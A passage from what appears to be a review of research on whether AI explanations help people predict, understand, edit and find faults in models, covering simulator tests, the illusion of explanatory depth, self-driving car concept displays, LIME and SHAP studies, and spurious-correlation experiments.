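Stronger simulators tend to gain less from explanations, but simulator strength can't fully account for these results, because untrained explanations in the conversation test didn't help weak simulators either. The task and the baseline probably both matter, but none of these experiments changes one while keeping the other the same. For now, the positive results apply best to short questions with a few relevant facts. They provide little evidence about whether a model can explain its own strange mistakes.

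### Simulators that bypass the explanation

A simulator can also predict a model's answer by doing the task itself, as Poché and colleagues found with classifiers. Their simulators mostly made the same predictions with or without explanations. On one set of film reviews, the predictions matched the true answer nearly 100% of the time, although the classifier was wrong in half the cases.

Very different explanations could also lead to the same score. For a classifier that sorted biographies by profession, one method linked "dentist" to words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another mainly showed that words such as "professor" and "faculty" counted against "dentist". The simulator scored 71.2% with explanations from either method. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most on difficult tasks, such as distinguishing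 anger from annoyance.

Poché and colleagues do not claim that simulators never use explanations. They tested only fairly small simulators without step-by-step reasoning, and the systems they explained were classifiers, not language models explaining themselves. But a simulator in a what-if test could take the same shortcut: it could ignore GPT-4's explanation and work out independently whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca.

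This shortcut raises accuracy both with and without explanations, so it can inflate a measure that has no baseline, such as precision, but not the simulatability gain. But it can make the gain too small, because a simulator may ignore an explanation that would have helped a more attentive reader. This could partly explain why untrained explanations had no effect in the conversation test. It can't explain why trained explanations made strong simulators worse, since an explanation that a simulator ignores can't lower its accuracy.

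### What a simulator's success shows about people

Human participants made predictions in only two of these six papers. Chen and colleagues used crowdworkers for the yes/no questions and GPT-4 for a second task, and the crowdworkers always saw an explanation. Only *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* compared people's predictions with and without self-explanations, and its 28 volunteers were all students.

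The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to variants of 50 questions. In the first round they saw the original question and answer, and in the second they also saw GPT-4's explanation. Unlike the simulators, they had to make a prediction every time. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. With so few people, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Practice could also have contributed, because the explanations always came second. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

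| How the question changed | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Strength of a word changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| A condition reversed with "if" | 36% | 40% |
| New question generated by a language model | 53% | 53% |

People did worse than a coin toss when the new question reversed a condition. One original question asked whether you could replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars, and GPT-4 answered no. The new question asked whether you could if someone modified the Oscars to match the pins in size, shape and weight. GPT-4 had mentioned size and weight in its explanation, which suggests that its answer would change. But it had also written that Oscars are awards and that the game would probably damage them, which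 suggests that its answer would stay the same. A reader can't tell from the explanation which of these reasons mattered.

The volunteers also wrote down how they made their predictions. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that people could apply directly to the new question. In other cases, a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly assumed that the comparison determined how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

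A simulator's success shows that the explanation contained usable information and that at least one reader could extract it. A simulator always processes the entire text, but a person might not read it all. Most participants in Spillner and colleagues' experiment missed an instruction hidden in an explanation. People and simulators can also draw different conclusions. On the questions that the volunteers answered, the simulators made the same yes/no prediction as the people only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but they had asked only what answer the explanation implied.

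A simulator also doesn't have to remember anything, because the explanation is part of its input when it makes the prediction. The 28 volunteers could likewise see the explanation on the screen. Hong and Roth removed the explanations in a separate test with language models. They trained small "student" models to imitate another model's answers, some with its explanations and some without, and then tested them on new questions with no explanations. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently improved the students' predictions. The influential sentences had helped GPT-5 mini when they were in its input, but training on them did not reliably help the students. None of the six papers reports a similar test with people, who would read an explanation and then predict what the model does next without being able to see it.

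## Asking people to say how the system works

In Baer and colleagues' experiment, nearly half of the people who predicted the AI well couldn't say what it looked for. To find out what people believe about a system, researchers have to ask them. The table applies the three main ways of asking to the imaginary lender that gives points for income and subtracts them for debt and late payments.

| Method | What the applicant does | How researchers score it |
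|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Rates "I understand how the system decides" from 1 to 7 | The rating is the score |
| Written explanation | Describes in their own words how the lender decides | Points for correct statements, often with deductions for wrong ones |
| Nearest-neighbour task | Picks the account closest to their own belief, such as "It refuses everyone who earns under €3,000" or "It weighs income against debt and late payments" | Right or wrong, sometimes combined with the person's confidence |

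Self-ratings take seconds and work for any system, and the researchers don't need to know how the system works. But this means a rating can't show whether the person is right.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people overestimate how well they understand the way things work, and named this the illusion of explanatory depth. In the standard procedure, people rate from 1 to 7 how well they understand something such as a zipper, explain how it works in as much detail as they can, and then rate their understanding again. The second rating tends to be lower, presumably because people notice gaps in their knowledge when they try to explain. Researchers have found the illusion for crossbows, tides, voting and mental disorders. It seems to be weak or absent for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for procedures,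 such as baking cookies.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists four likely reasons why people overestimate how well they understand something. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. They can name the parts of a thing and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. They don't know what a complete explanation would include, whereas it is obvious what counts as naming a capital city. Most people also rarely practise explaining complicated things. Feature attributions could easily encourage the second mistake. Someone who reads that income and debt affected a decision may not notice that they don't know how the system combines the two.

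Trying to explain how one thing works also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand other things, which suggests that the drop comes not only from discovering gaps in what they know about the thing they explained. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them, and rate all six again. The ratings fell for the five devices that people hadn't explained as well as for the one they had. In a later experiment with 264 people, the topics included zippers, snow and trade with China, and explaining one topic lowered people's ratings of unrelated ones. Those who explained speedometers became more confident about speedometers but less confident about everything else.

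In another of the experiments, with 327 people, a control group copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, by about half as much as those of the people who gave explanations. So some of the drop comes from answering the same question twice, perhaps because people assume something was wrong with their first answer. If people rate their understanding of an AI lower after trying to explain it, they may have found a gap in their knowledge of that AI, or they may just feel less knowledgeable in general. Without a control group, researchers can't tell how much of the drop comes from the repeated question.

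### Ratings before and after a test

Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion among people who mostly had no practical knowledge of AI. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website, where a model of 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of default. They saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet, with cells coloured according to their SHAP values. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could also load other requests or invent a borrower and see what the model predicted.

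Forty people took part under supervision on a video call, and 107 crowd workers did so on their own. The crowd workers first spent five minutes looking at predictions without explanations. Everyone then explored the explanations, wrote 50 to 100 words about how the model worked, answered eight prediction questions, and saw how many they got right. They rated their understanding after each stage. The researchers told them that 1 meant knowing which inputs the model had, 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the inputs, and 7 meant also knowing the effect of particular values and how the inputs interacted.

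| Stage just completed | Average rating, supervised | Average rating, crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The crowd workers rated their understanding of the model higher after exploring the SHAP explanations, but by the end their average rating was lower than before they had seen any. On average, they answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, and the supervised participants answered 2.85. Guessing would have produced about 1.9 correct answers. The test was quite strict, since most questions required people to choose the correct one of five risk ranges, and on average their answers were only about one range off. They evidently knew something about the model's behaviour,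 but every participant saw the explanations before the test, so we can't tell whether that knowledge came from SHAP, from the predictions, or from common sense about borrowers.

The supervised participants behaved much like people who try to explain a zipper, and 48% of them lowered their rating of their understanding after writing an explanation. Among the crowd workers, neither writing nor answering the questions made a significant difference. Their ratings dropped only when they saw their scores. Being asked for a rating repeatedly can't explain this drop, because they had already rated themselves twice more with almost no change. But almost anyone would lower their rating after learning that they had got most of the answers wrong. The crowd workers were clearly overconfident, but trying to explain the model didn't make them notice it. They spent an average of 3.8 minutes exploring the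 explanations, compared with 9.8 for the supervised participants. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining something to oneself corrects overconfidence only in people who are willing to put in the effort.

Judged by the second rating alone, SHAP would have looked successful. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) relied on this kind of rating in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*. They showed 128 people charts from seven AI systems, including SHAP plots and heat maps, with and without an explanatory text by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The researchers varied the order of the two versions, since the comparison could have been hard to interpret if the text had always come second.

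Truss and colleagues call their measure "perceived understanding" and acknowledge that their design couldn't measure mental models objectively. The texts may well have taught people how to read the charts, but they also contained information that could raise ratings without teaching anything about the model. For example, the text about a system that finds faulty circuit boards mentioned that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That gives people a reason to trust the heat maps but doesn't help them understand how the model recognises a fault. A few prediction questions like Chromik and colleagues' would have shown whether people who felt they understood the models better actually did.

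### Marking written explanations

A written explanation, unlike a rating, can be wrong, so someone has to mark it. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, asked 124 people to describe how an AI agent played a simple war game. The agent's designers had helped to write the marking scheme, which gave 25% for each of four ideas:

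- The agent acts consistently.
- It tries to maximise its score.
- It attacks enemies rather than friends.
- It prefers large, healthy targets.

People could earn small bonus marks for subtler observations, such as noticing that the agent took future points into account, and lose a few marks for misconceptions. Two researchers independently marked the same 20% of the answers and agreed 90.2% of the time. One of them then marked the rest.

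Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, collected answers from 69 people during and after three board games between two AI agents. They counted every mention of an idea:

score = sum of (weight of each idea × number of times the person mentioned it)

The creator of one of the agents decided which ideas counted and roughly how much. People gained 15 points each time they noticed that the agent ignored its opponent's moves, and lost 15 each time they wrote that it was learning. The exact weights hardly mattered. When the researchers tried four sets of weights, the ten lowest-scoring people were the same every time, and so were nine of the top ten. A bigger problem is that someone who makes the same correct point three times gets three times the credit.

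Both marking schemes required someone who knew how the agent worked, and for a large neural network there may be no such person. People may also understand more than their written answers show, because they can't put something into words or think it too obvious to mention.

In the nearest-neighbour task, people choose from a list the account closest to what they believe instead of writing their own, so researchers can score the answers instantly. But the list may suggest an explanation that people would never have thought of themselves. People also have to choose an account even if they have no opinion or their belief isn't on the list. With only two options, about half of those who guess will be right.

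### Explanations in a self-driving car

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2026) combined the nearest-neighbour task with written answers and predictions. The car's planning software is a neural network that compares 146 possible paths and follows the one it scores as most similar to human driving. The researchers replaced the network's last layer with two new ones. The first estimates how well the situation fits concepts such as "Close to another vehicle" or "Close to cyclist". The second calculates each path's score from these estimates alone. A screen in the car shows the estimates as percentages.

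Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the scores depend only on the concepts. A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the road, because it includes any mistakes the software makes in detecting concepts. When the software detected a concept in test data, it was right only 23% of the time.

The researchers first tried the system on a private track, with a trained safety driver at the wheel. They hadn't planned any particular malfunctions, but three situations surprised the driver:

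- **Parked vehicles.** The car kept stopping just before a passenger pickup zone, and the driver thought the zone was the reason. The screen showed "Close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further from some parked vehicles, the percentage fell and the car set off.
- **A traffic cone.** The car kept braking beside a cone, which the driver blamed. The screen showed "Approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. The team removed the cone, and the car still stopped in the same place.
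- **A cyclist.** The car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. The researchers later discovered that the planning software couldn't take in information about cyclists at all. It had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had stopped the car.

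These tests show explanations correcting real misunderstandings, in conditions that few other experiments match. However, the driver also learned from moving the car and removing the cone, and nobody drove the same route without explanations for comparison. In the test with the parked vehicles, the researchers used a version of the software in which the concepts ran alongside the scoring without affecting it. That explanation was therefore not causally faithful in their sense, although the result of moving the car supported it.

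To see whether other people would learn the same lessons, Kenny and colleagues showed recordings of the three situations to 30 laypeople and nine experts, who were drivers and engineers at the company Motional. Participants chose which of two reasons for the car's behavior was closer to their own belief. They also predicted what the car would do if something were different, explained their prediction in writing, and rated their confidence. They then watched the same recording with the explanation on the screen and answered again.

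The researchers combined choice and confidence into one number by making the confidence negative when the choice was wrong. With confidence rated from 0 to 100, someone who was wrong with a confidence of 60 and then right with a confidence of 70 would go from −60 to +70. Someone who stuck with the wrong reason but became less sure of it would also count as having improved. By this measure, explanations improved the mental models of eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 laypeople. GPT-5 compared the written answers with the true reasons, and the laypeople's answers were usually closer to the truth after they saw the explanation.

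People whose mental models improved on the nearest-neighbour task also tended to improve their predictions (*p* = 0.02 for experts and *p* < 0.001 for laypeople). Kenny and colleagues conclude that prediction can serve as "a reliable proxy for mental model goodness". If so, researchers could test predictions instead of marking essays and writing lists of beliefs.

The survey has two weaknesses as evidence for this. No group watched the recordings twice without an explanation, so some of the improvement could have come from a second viewing. The explanation could also have pointed to the right option. Someone who has just seen "Approaching stopped vehicle" on the screen doesn't need much understanding to choose a vehicle that isn't there over the cone.

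### Perception, comprehension and projection

A larger experiment by the same researchers dealt with both problems. It used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, where a human drove the car and the software ran in the background. The researchers picked moments when the car's behaviour resembled the surprises on the track, such as stopping unnecessarily, and matched them with ordinary moments. They showed the 12 recordings to 100 people and analysed the answers of 99. One group saw the concepts, and the other saw the car's speed and steering, so both groups had something extra to look at.

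After each recording the screen went black, and participants answered six questions with two options each. This is a standard way to test situation awareness, or how well someone follows what is going on. Four questions tested perception, one tested comprehension, and one tested projection, which means anticipating what would happen next or under other conditions. The table shows Cohen's *d*, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Positive numbers mean the group that saw the concepts did better.

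| Type of question | Example | *d*, surprising events | *d*, ordinary events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What are the inputs to the car's software? | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Comprehension | Why is the car doing that? | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| Projection | What would the car do if…? | 0.61 | −0.14 |

All three differences for surprising events were significant. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average person who saw the concepts did better at projection than about 73% of the comparison group, and better at perception than about 90%. The larger effect on perception is to be expected, since the concepts practically listed what the software had detected and people only had to remember them for a few seconds. The projection questions are better evidence of a mental model, because people had to work out something that hadn't been on the screen.

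For ordinary events, no difference was significant after correction for multiple tests, and Kenny and colleagues conclude that the explanations did no harm. The comprehension result leaves some doubt about this, because a *d* of −0.51 is not small and its *p*-value would be about 0.01 without the correction. People who see reasons on a screen may start to find something strange in normal driving.

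### Better descriptions but worse predictions

In two experiments with game-playing agents, explanations helped people describe an agent but sometimes made them worse at predicting it. Hamid and colleagues' participants watched a version of tic-tac-toe with 36 squares, in which the winner needed four in a row. For each square, the agent estimated its chances of winning and losing. It then chose its moves according to a score:

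score of a square = chance of winning − chance of losing

Of the 69 participants, 34 saw the original explanations, which were mainly charts of these scores. The other 35 saw a version that the development team had revised to suit people who solve problems in different ways. It also gave the exact chances for each square and listed the "Top 5 Moves" the agent had considered on its previous turn.

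People who saw the revised version wrote better descriptions, scoring 129.06 on average compared with 109.12. They were more likely to write that the agent picked high-scoring squares and less likely to call it random or illogical. The evidence for the overall difference is weak, because the researchers tested only for an improvement (*p* = 0.0489), and a test for a difference in either direction would have given a *p*-value of about 0.10.

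Before each of 17 moves, participants also predicted where the agent would play. Hamid and colleagues measured how far off they were:

prediction error = |score of the agent's move − score of the predicted move|

In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues recommend measuring the error in a prediction as the difference between the score of the square the agent plays and the score of the square the person predicted. If the agent plays a square with a score of 0.62, someone who predicted a square with a score of 0.60 has an error of 0.02, and someone who predicted one with a score of −0.10 has an error of 0.72. They recommend this measure because marking predictions as right or wrong treats both people as equally wrong. With it, they saw differences between the groups on six of the 17 moves, compared with only one when they marked predictions as right or wrong.

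The group with the revised explanations had a slightly higher average error (0.126 compared with 0.113, *p* = 0.089). The difference varied from move to move, and the "Top 5 Moves" seem to have been the main reason. When the game continued much as before, one of the five was often a good guess for the next turn. When the opponent had just changed the situation, the list was out of date. On the ninth move of the first game, the right square wasn't on the list. Only eight of the 35 people with the revised explanations predicted it, compared with 20 of the 34 with the original ones. (Marking predictions as right or wrong is enough to show this difference, so the case against that method may be a little overstated.)

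Anderson and colleagues' experiment shows a similar pattern. The agent controlled a tank and chose 14 times which of several objects to attack. Participants predicted each choice, then saw what the agent did. One group saw no explanation, another saw heat maps of what had influenced the agent, a third saw bars showing how many points of each kind the agent expected from each option, and the last saw both the heat maps and the bars.

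People who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw none (*p* = 0.005). But at decisions 6, 9 and 11, people who saw both made the worst predictions of any group, while people with no explanations made the best. The researchers think people who saw both had too much to take in. Participants who saw the bars, alone or with the heat maps, reported a heavier mental load than those who saw only heat maps, and some tried to consider everything at once.

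At other points the explanations helped. Most people expected the agent to attack an enemy tank that was threatening a friendly city, but the agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack. People who had seen the bars were better at predicting this. Anderson and colleagues note that these differences would have cancelled out if all the decisions had been combined. No group clearly improved over the 14 decisions.

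### Why the results differ

In the car survey, people had to name the cause of an event and then predict what would happen if that cause were absent or different. The same fact answers both questions. Anyone who knows that the cone isn't making the car brake can predict that removing it won't stop the braking. It would be strange if people improved on only one question.

In the games, people described the agent's behavior in general but had to predict one particular move, so a correct description could leave out what they needed for the prediction. For example, someone could correctly write that the agent chooses squares with high scores without knowing which of the 36 squares had the highest score.

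A correct generalisation can lead to a wrong prediction. Anderson and colleagues gave marks for saying that the agent preferred healthy targets, but at decision 6 it attacked the enemy with the lowest health. One participant who had seen both kinds of explanation argued that the agent attacked enemies with more health, and predicted the wrong target. Another, who had seen no explanations, picked the right one "because it is the lowest health of all of the enemy objects". That reason would earn no marks as a general account of the agent.

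The explanations also referred to different moments. In the car, the concepts described the event that people then had to explain. The "Top 5 Moves" list described the previous turn, and the position had changed by the time people made their prediction. The list was accurate for that turn, and people learned from it that the agent relied on its scores, but they mistakenly used it as a forecast of the next turn.

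Finally, Kenny and colleagues asked whether the same individuals improved at both tasks, whereas the game experiments compared the averages of groups given different explanations. Both kinds of result can occur together. Suppose people who describe an agent well also tend to predict it well. A new explanation could still raise everyone's description score by 20 points and make everyone's predictions slightly worse. People who described the agent better would still predict it better, but a researcher who judged the explanation only by predictions would conclude that it had damaged people's mental models.

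The game experiments show that prediction isn't a reliable proxy for every kind of understanding. They don't show that explanations generally make predictions worse, because Hamid and colleagues' overall difference could be due to chance, and Anderson and colleagues picked out three decisions from 14 after seeing the results. Prediction works best as a test when the answer depends directly on the belief being tested, and the cyclist on the test track shows how easily an experimenter could choose the wrong question. A driver who believed that the planning software had noticed the cyclist would have predicted correctly, every time, that the car would stop. To expose the mistake, someone would have had to ask what the car would do with its emergency system switched off.

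## Testing whether people can change the system and find its faults

In Kenny and colleagues' experiment, the safety driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles and so learned why it wouldn't set off. Some researchers test this kind of intervention by asking participants to change an input, or the system itself, to get a particular result. Others test whether participants can criticize a system by asking them when it goes wrong, what bad reason it relies on, or which of two systems is worse. These tasks are closer than prediction tasks to what many people want from an explanation. For example, a rejected loan applicant wants to know how to get the loan, and an auditor wants to know whether the lender was right to refuse it.

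### How researchers score these tests

| Test | Task with the imaginary lender | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an input | Alter a refused application so that the lender approves it | Share of decisions reversed, or how far the score moves |
| Changing the system | Remove an input that the lender shouldn't use | Accuracy on new applicants afterwards |
| Failure prediction | Say which of the lender's decisions are wrong | Faults caught and false alarms |
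| Naming the wrong reason | Say what the lender relies on but shouldn't | Share of people who name it |
| Comparing systems | Choose the worse of two lenders | Right or wrong |

Rong and colleagues call the first of these tests a manipulation task. It reverses a what-if question, since people start with the output they want and have to find a change that produces it. To test whether people can find faults, researchers often plant one so that they know the correct answer. If the system predicts an amount, such as a price, they can also measure how far people's estimates depart from a bad prediction.

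A false alarm is a report of a fault that isn't there, such as calling a correct decision wrong or blaming an input that the system doesn't use. Researchers need two numbers to take false alarms into account:

hit rate = faulty cases reported / all faulty cases

false alarm rate = sound cases reported / all sound cases

Suppose the lender makes 20 decisions, five of them wrong. A loan officer reports eight as wrong, including four that are. The hit rate is 4/5, or 80%, and the false alarm rate is 4/15, or about 27%. A colleague who reports all 20 has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100%, and has learned nothing about the lender. An experiment that uses a single faulty system and counts only the faults caught can't show this difference between the two officers.

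### Editing hotel reviews

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) reports the most thorough test of changing an input. Its models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People get only about 60% of such reviews right, while the models got almost 90%, so participants couldn't predict the models' answers well just by judging the reviews themselves.

The 173 participants each worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For each one, they guessed the model's verdict, saw the verdict and the model's confidence in it, and then had three minutes to edit the review to lower that confidence and, if possible, reverse the verdict. The confidence updated as they typed. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they couldn't change what the review said about the stay. Most groups also saw explanations, which highlighted influential words, but only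 during training. One test review followed every two training reviews, so participants didn't have to remember much for long.

One model was linear, meaning it added up a weight for each word. The other was BERT, a neural network. For BERT, some participants saw words highlighted by LIME or by integrated gradients, another local attribution method. Others saw words highlighted by their weights in a linear "student" model, which the researchers had trained on other reviews to imitate BERT's verdicts. The student matched BERT 88.2% of the time. One group also saw a list of the 20 words that had the largest student weights for each verdict.

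| Model and explanation in training | Correct guesses | Verdicts reversed in training | Verdicts reversed in test | Fall in confidence in test, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Linear, its own weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
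| BERT, student's weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT, student's weights and word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses, even for the linear model. But people who had seen the word list reversed far more of BERT's predictions in the test than people who had seen no explanation, which is the experiment's clearest evidence of learning. About one in five of their edits used words from the list, both in training and after they could no longer see it. Everyone could watch the model's confidence change during the test and try again, so trial and error can't explain the difference between the groups.

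The other results are less encouraging. Seeing the linear model's weights during training more than quadrupled the share of verdicts that people reversed, but made almost no difference once the weights were removed. Arora and colleagues report that these participants still lowered the model's confidence by about three points more than the comparison group did, and call this difference significant. However, the evidence for it is weak, because its 95% confidence interval (−0.2 to 6.0) includes zero.

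Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few links between words and verdicts without learning how the model combines them. The same could happen with the imaginary lender. Someone who knows that paying off debt raises the score can improve an application, but can't say whether the applicant has 18 points or 22. Editing is also easier than predicting because the person already knows the current verdict and only has to move it in one direction. The participants with the word list had learned something they could use, but it may have been little more than which words affect the verdict.

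People may need more than highlighted words to see the general patterns behind them. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) reports that participants who saw only the highlighting either ignored it or made up their own explanations, which were often wrong. When a language model suggested a general pattern behind the words, eight participants began to reason about patterns instead of single words. But participants tended to accept suggestions that matched their own rules of thumb.

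### Changing the system itself

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) asked crowdworkers with no expertise in machine learning to improve a classifier. The classifier sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, but relied partly on authors' names and other details that would be useless for classifying text from elsewhere. The workers saw ten posts, each with the ten words that had influenced the classifier most, and marked words it should ignore.

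The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words and showed it to new workers. Ten people took part in the first round. In each of the next two rounds, five more people worked on each classifier from the round before, so the last round produced 250 classifiers. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes in total and removed about 200 words when an algorithm had chosen a varied set of posts to explain. The researchers measured the classifiers' accuracy on religious and atheist websites that the workers had never seen, and it rose substantially.

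This is a good measure of whether a change was useful, since nobody could raise the score by memorising the posts. It's a weaker measure of understanding, because the workers only had to recognise that a word had nothing to do with religion, and no comparison group tried to do this from the posts alone.

Most users don't have researchers who can retrain the system for them. *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020) found in two experiments that people expected a model to correct itself whether or not they had given it feedback or seen explanations. A user could therefore identify a fault correctly but wrongly expect the model to fix it.

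### Huskies, wolves and snow

In the best-known test of fault-finding, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. In its training pictures, every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did, so it learned to predict "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light area at the bottom. The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course.

The students first saw ten pictures with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the students' answers and decided by majority vote whether each student had mentioned the snow or background.

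| Answer | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, since it seems unlikely that 13 more students would have reached the same idea just by looking at the ten pictures again. But nobody looked again without explanations, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The experiment also didn't include a reliable classifier, so students who had become suspicious of any classifier that paid attention to the background would have seemed just as perceptive.

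*LIMEtree* (2020) raises a separate doubt about the method. To find out which parts of a picture matter, LIME covers some of them and records how the output changes. If it covers snow with the snow's average colour, the off-white patch still looks like snow, so the output may hardly change. An explanation can therefore depend on the colour of the cover. This is a bigger problem when the explanation is the only evidence of what the system relies on than it is in the students' test, where Ribeiro and colleagues had checked the classifier's reliance on snow with 60 other pictures.

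Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a second version of the classifier of religious posts after removing many of the misleading words, and had people compare the two. The original was more accurate on posts from the same source (94.0% compared with 88.6%) but less accurate on the websites (57.3% compared with 69.0%). Crowdworkers who saw explanations of both were good at choosing the version that would work better in the real world, whereas someone who relied on the usual accuracy score would have chosen the original.

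### Faults that people don't know to look for

Ribeiro and colleagues' students saw two revealing mistakes, and snow is easy to see. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested less favourable conditions. They trained image classifiers to rely on a signal, which was a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm the fault, they added the signal to pictures without it and checked how often the model switched to the answer it had learned to associate with that signal. They counted a model as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time.

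In one experiment, 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some participants about possible misleading signals. A good explanation should lower the ratings of faulty models but not of sound ones. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
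|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept-based explanation rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people without the warning. That conclusion may be slightly harsh, because heat maps and concepts lowered the median rating of the faulty model by a point compared with the sound one, which didn't happen without explanations. Still, a rating of 3 is neutral, and a hospital might well use a faulty model that was rated neutral.

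The concept method succeeded, but it measures how much a model depends on concepts that someone chose in advance, so it can reveal reliance on a hospital's tag only if someone thought to test for tags. People who saw the influential training pictures gave both models the same rating, so the pictures made them cautious without helping them tell whether a model had the fault.

Explanations can also cause false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps from sound and faulty models for the same pictures, all of which contained the misleading signal. If the two heat maps look alike, someone may conclude that the sound model has the fault. For dog pictures with a tag, the similarity scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.73, and the researchers regard 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The heat maps often highlighted the tag even when the model didn't use it. But with blurred backgrounds, they didn't reliably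 reveal the fault, even to someone who knew what to look for.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown faults, and proposes a way to compare how well explanation methods do this. But a difference between explanations of sound and faulty models is useful only if people notice it and know what it means.

### Data scientists who took the charts at face value

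Expertise doesn't guarantee that people will notice problems. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The data scientists used either SHAP or charts from a generalised additive model, whose prediction is the sum of a separate effect for each input. The researchers had built six common problems into the task, and counted a problem as found if the person expressed any confusion or suspicion about it or said it needed more testing.

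Even by this generous standard, the data scientists found an average of only 2.5 problems. Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, but only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were three names for the same category. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

For one planted problem, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, so the charts showed a sharp rise in predicted income at exactly 38. Seven of the 11 participants raised no concern. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP, and was satisfied. The test couldn't have exposed the fault, because the model and the chart both accurately reflected the corrupted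 data.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Some saw genuine charts, while others saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less willing to put it into use and no more likely to voice suspicions. About two thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for use.

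Many people couldn't have criticised the model properly because they didn't understand the charts. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the scores in the explanations of single decisions. People who read the charts more accurately, or who had used machine learning for longer, rated the model less fit for use. This suggests that understanding an explanation makes people more critical, but they may have been more careful or knowledgeable to begin with. Since everyone used charts, neither part of the research shows how many problems people would have found without them.

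### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

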